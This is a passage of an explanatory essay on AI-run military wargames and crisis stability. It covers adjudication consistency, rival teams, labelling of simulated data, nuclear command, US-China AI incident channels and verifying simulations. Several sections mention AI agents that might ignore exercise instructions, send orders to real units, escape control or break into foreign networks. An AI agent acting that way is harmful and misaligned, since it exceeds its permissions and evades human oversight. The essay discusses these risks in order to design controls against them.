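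When the AI could set the target freely, rerunning the AI changed 14 to 16 per cent of outcomes. When it started from a number in the rulebook and could only adjust it, 3 to 6 per cent changed. These differences compound over a campaign. If Arden's invasion depends on five rulings, each with a 15 per cent chance of changing, a second run will repeat all five only 44 per cent of the time. If each has a 5 per cent chance, it will repeat them all 77 per cent of the time.

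A summary percentage can hide how much individual rulings depend on the adjudicator. A panel of four AI adjudicators reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successful moves changed by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out. Some conclusions also rest on few rulings, and one of the original exercise's published findings relied on only 15. Epstein proposes that every report include an "adjudication statement" giving the method, how often the adjudicator gives different rulings on the same move, and how many rulings support each conclusion.

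The experiment measured consistency, so it can't show which rulings were right. Its results are also a reason to be careful with ranges, because the spread of opinion within the panel didn't indicate which rulings were fragile. A cabinet that wants a war can still focus on the upper figure in a range such as "10 to 60 per cent".

### A second team

A rival team with its own model could catch mistakes that the planners have stopped noticing. Suppose each team has a 20 per cent chance of approving a plan that would fail. If their errors are independent, the chance that both approve it is 4 per cent, but it stays at 20 per cent if the error lies in an intelligence report that both teams use.

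Buying a second AI model may achieve little. In Epstein's test, replacing Anthropic's Opus 5 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the outcome only about 3 percentage points more often than running the same model twice, a difference too small for nine games to confirm. A second team needs different data and assumptions, and a reason to look for failure.

Governments have tried competing analysis, with mixed results. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet forces and intentions. Most of its members were more pessimistic about the Soviet Union than the agency's analysts, and they overstated several Soviet weapons programmes. A second team chosen for its pessimism could make Arden more afraid of Brask without making the estimate more accurate.

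### Keeping simulated data out of real operations

The false alarm of 1979 began when test data appeared on a live display. Eurasia Review proposes labelling fictional events and keeping the labels attached through every summary, export and exchange between allies. If a report loses its label, the system should not treat it as verified intelligence.

The proposal also limits what an AI agent can do if the label fails. Suppose an agent in Arden's exercise needs to send orders to a real supply ship. Its permission would cover only that ship and the approved orders, and would expire when the exercise ended. The ship's own systems would enforce these limits, because the agent might not follow an instruction in its prompt to treat everything as an exercise.

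Exercise directors would then try to make the controls fail. They might remove a label, replay an old briefing or send a simulated order towards a real unit, and record what the system blocked, what reached an officer and how long it took to regain control. NATO's revised AI strategy already calls for traceability, but it doesn't prescribe this test. The enemy in the exercise can be as inventive as before, because the controls limit only what its moves can set off outside the exercise. That is the answer to critics who could object that such controls make exercises slow and artificial.

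### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement addresses the danger of a machine launching a war by itself, but it sets no rules for inspection and does not cover the advice leaders receive. If a president ordered a nuclear strike because a simulation gave it a 90 per cent chance of success, a person would still have made the decision, which is consistent with the statement.

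The human role can also become a formality. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) cites testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that staff sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds checking a target suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. The testimony remains largely unverified. Rautenbach wants governments to fund dozens or even hundreds of simplified wargames in which people face the same crisis with and without AI advice, to find out how the advice affects nuclear decisions.

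Participants in the IST exercise suggested that AI in nuclear command should give leaders more time to check for false alarms and deception. They were uneasy about a fictional program that estimated the risk of escalation, but some thought it would be useful if it offered ways to reduce that risk.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly went further than the 2024 statement by demanding human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The nine included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Their votes don't show that they want machines to decide, since the United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear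 decisions. But Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and most of the governments this one is meant to restrain don't support it.

Support for broader talks on military AI has also weakened among the major powers. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that only Russia and North Korea opposed a draft on the subject in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2024. When the Assembly voted in 2025 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, 167 states were in favour, but the United States, Israel and Burundi joined Russia and North Korea in voting against.

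Two developments in late 2026 did little to change this. A UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, but the text excludes military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). At a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 75 states called for human control and warned about AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states did not attend, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

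### Notice of exercises

Arden could reduce the chance that Brask mistakes a rehearsal for an attack by announcing its exercises in advance. European states, the United States and Canada agreed in Stockholm in 1986 to give 42 days' notice of land exercises involving at least 13,000 troops, and to allow inspections. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each year they would give 14 days' notice of a major exercise involving heavy bombers.

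Troop numbers are a poor guide to which simulations will alarm a rival. Able Archer, for example, needed few soldiers. Brask may be unable to detect an AI-run wargame inside a sealed computer, in which case the game needs no announcement. An announcement matters when the game produces something Brask can detect, such as unusual radio traffic or aircraft leaving their bases.

An attacker can abuse the system, as Russia did when it described much of its build-up around Ukraine as exercises. In February 2022 Ukraine used a European agreement to ask for an explanation. Russia gave none, which was itself a warning but didn't prevent the invasion.

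### Crisis channels and the US-Chinese dialogue

A direct line between governments lets one side explain an accident before the other reacts. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a line works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

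Verbal reassurance alone may not lower the estimate much either. Arden's warning model put the chance of an attack at 32 per cent after Brask dispersed its fighters. Suppose Brask calls to say the move is a precaution. A peaceful Brask would certainly say this, but a Brask planning an attack would say it 80 per cent of the time, so the estimate falls only to 27 per cent. That is still above the 20 per cent threshold beyond which Arden does better to strike first. Suppose Brask instead invites observers to its airfields. It would do this 90 per cent of the time if peaceful and 10 per cent of the time if planning an attack, so the estimate falls from 32 to 5 per cent.

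At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The American text calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the notifications would concern national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

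The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would most likely be used when AI agents escape control. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests it could be triggered by an agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. If an agent in an American wargame broke into a Chinese military network, quick contact between the leaders could matter a great deal.

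In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the two sides still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

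Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement, but this is unconfirmed. The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. It also sets no deadline or format for the talks, as Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February.

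These talks could still become the place to discuss AI near nuclear command. Governments could, for example, tell each other which tasks they keep away from AI without describing how their systems work. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The two governments have so far announced a channel for incidents, but the published terms don't cover wargames or campaign simulations.

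### Running the same simulation

Rivals could also simulate an agreed scenario together, or ask a neutral institute to do it. This would aim to bring their estimates closer, in line with Blainey's theory of war. The best-known precedent is the negotiation of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in the late 1970s, when governments disagreed about what companies should pay to mine the deep seabed. India proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted none.

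Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a computer model of such a mine's costs and profits, and the delegates gradually accepted it as neutral. According to the model, India's fee would make mining uneconomic because companies would have to pay it years before they earned anything, but they could afford a smaller one. Both countries changed their positions. The United States still rejected the finished treaty in 1982, largely because of its rules on seabed mining.

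European governments had more lasting success with RAINS, a model of acid rain, which helped them set a different sulphur limit for each country in a 1994 treaty. It came from an institute in Austria that the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries had founded in 1972. Neutral ownership helped, as did scientists' ability to check the model against measurements of sulphur in the air.

Military secrets make a war much harder to model jointly. India and the United States could both gain from a profitable mine, but Arden and Brask can't both win the island, and each has a reason to bluff. Encryption could in principle let both states enter secret figures and see only the result. But Brask could run the calculation repeatedly with different numbers of airfields and work out from the results what Arden's missiles can do. Encryption also can't stop either side from entering false figures.

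Joint work is more promising on questions that can be answered with few secrets. In the 1980s American and Soviet scientists used climate models to study how smoke from burning cities might cool the earth. They disagreed about how severe the cooling would be, but neither group needed to know where the other country's submarines were. Arden and Brask could similarly use public data to simulate a false alarm, a collision at sea or the loss of trade after a war.

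Wargame results can influence policy even if nobody treats them as forecasts. Proud Prophet, an American wargame in 1983, ended in a nuclear exchange and helped turn officials away from the idea that they could control nuclear escalation, according to Rautenbach. There is no public record of rival governments jointly running an AI simulation of a war between them.

### What can a state prove about its simulation?

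Suppose Arden tells Brask that its best plan has only a 30 per cent chance of success. Brask would want proof. Wehsener and colleagues discuss zero-knowledge review, a mathematical method that lets someone prove a statement about a program without revealing the program. Arden would first publish a digital fingerprint of its simulation, which would change if anyone altered the code. It would then run the simulation and produce a proof that the program with that fingerprint returned 30 per cent.

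The proof would stop Arden from inventing the result, but it wouldn't show that the figures Arden entered were true or that the cabinet relied on that program. Above all, it couldn't show that Arden had no better simulation on another computer. If Arden were planning an attack, it would willingly demonstrate its most pessimistic model. Inspectors can count missile silos in a satellite photograph, but a program can exist in any number of copies, and it is almost impossible to prove that a state doesn't have one.

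Participants in the IST exercise also suggested tracking sales of powerful computer chips. Tracking could reveal roughly how much computing power a country has, but not whether it is simulating an invasion or training a chatbot. Wehsener and colleagues see considerable obstacles to a full arms control agreement on AI, partly because governments are still unsure what they would gain or lose by limiting it.

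Sharing tests is easier than proving what a model contains. Arden and Brask could each run their warning systems on the same hundred invented exercises and report how many the systems mistook for attacks. Each would benefit if the other's system raised fewer false alarms. A few participants worried that sharing too much about testing would help an adversary improve its weapons. This objection is stronger for tests of attack planning than for tests of warning systems. Brask also couldn't be sure that Arden had tested the system it really used.

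### Forces that make the forecast matter less

Brask can make Arden's simulation less dangerous without seeing it. If Brask spreads its fighters over several airfields with concrete shelters, the chance that Arden's surprise attack succeeds might fall from 60 per cent to 30, the same as the blockade's. Striking first would then gain Arden nothing over the blockade, and neither would be worth attempting, since Arden needs a chance of success above 40 per cent. Nuclear weapons on submarines would provide a much larger margin for error.

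Countries have long prepared to disperse their aircraft. During the Cold War Sweden built a network of dispersed air bases and used stretches of road as runways, and Finland still trains its pilots to land on motorways. The main obstacles are the cost of supplying several bases with extra crews, fuel and air defences, and the rival's search for new weaknesses.

The timing of dispersal also matters, because dispersing forces during a crisis can itself cause alarm. If Brask's fighters already fly from several airfields every week, the model has nothing new to detect, and Brask has no reason to rush them into the air when Arden's fleet begins an exercise.
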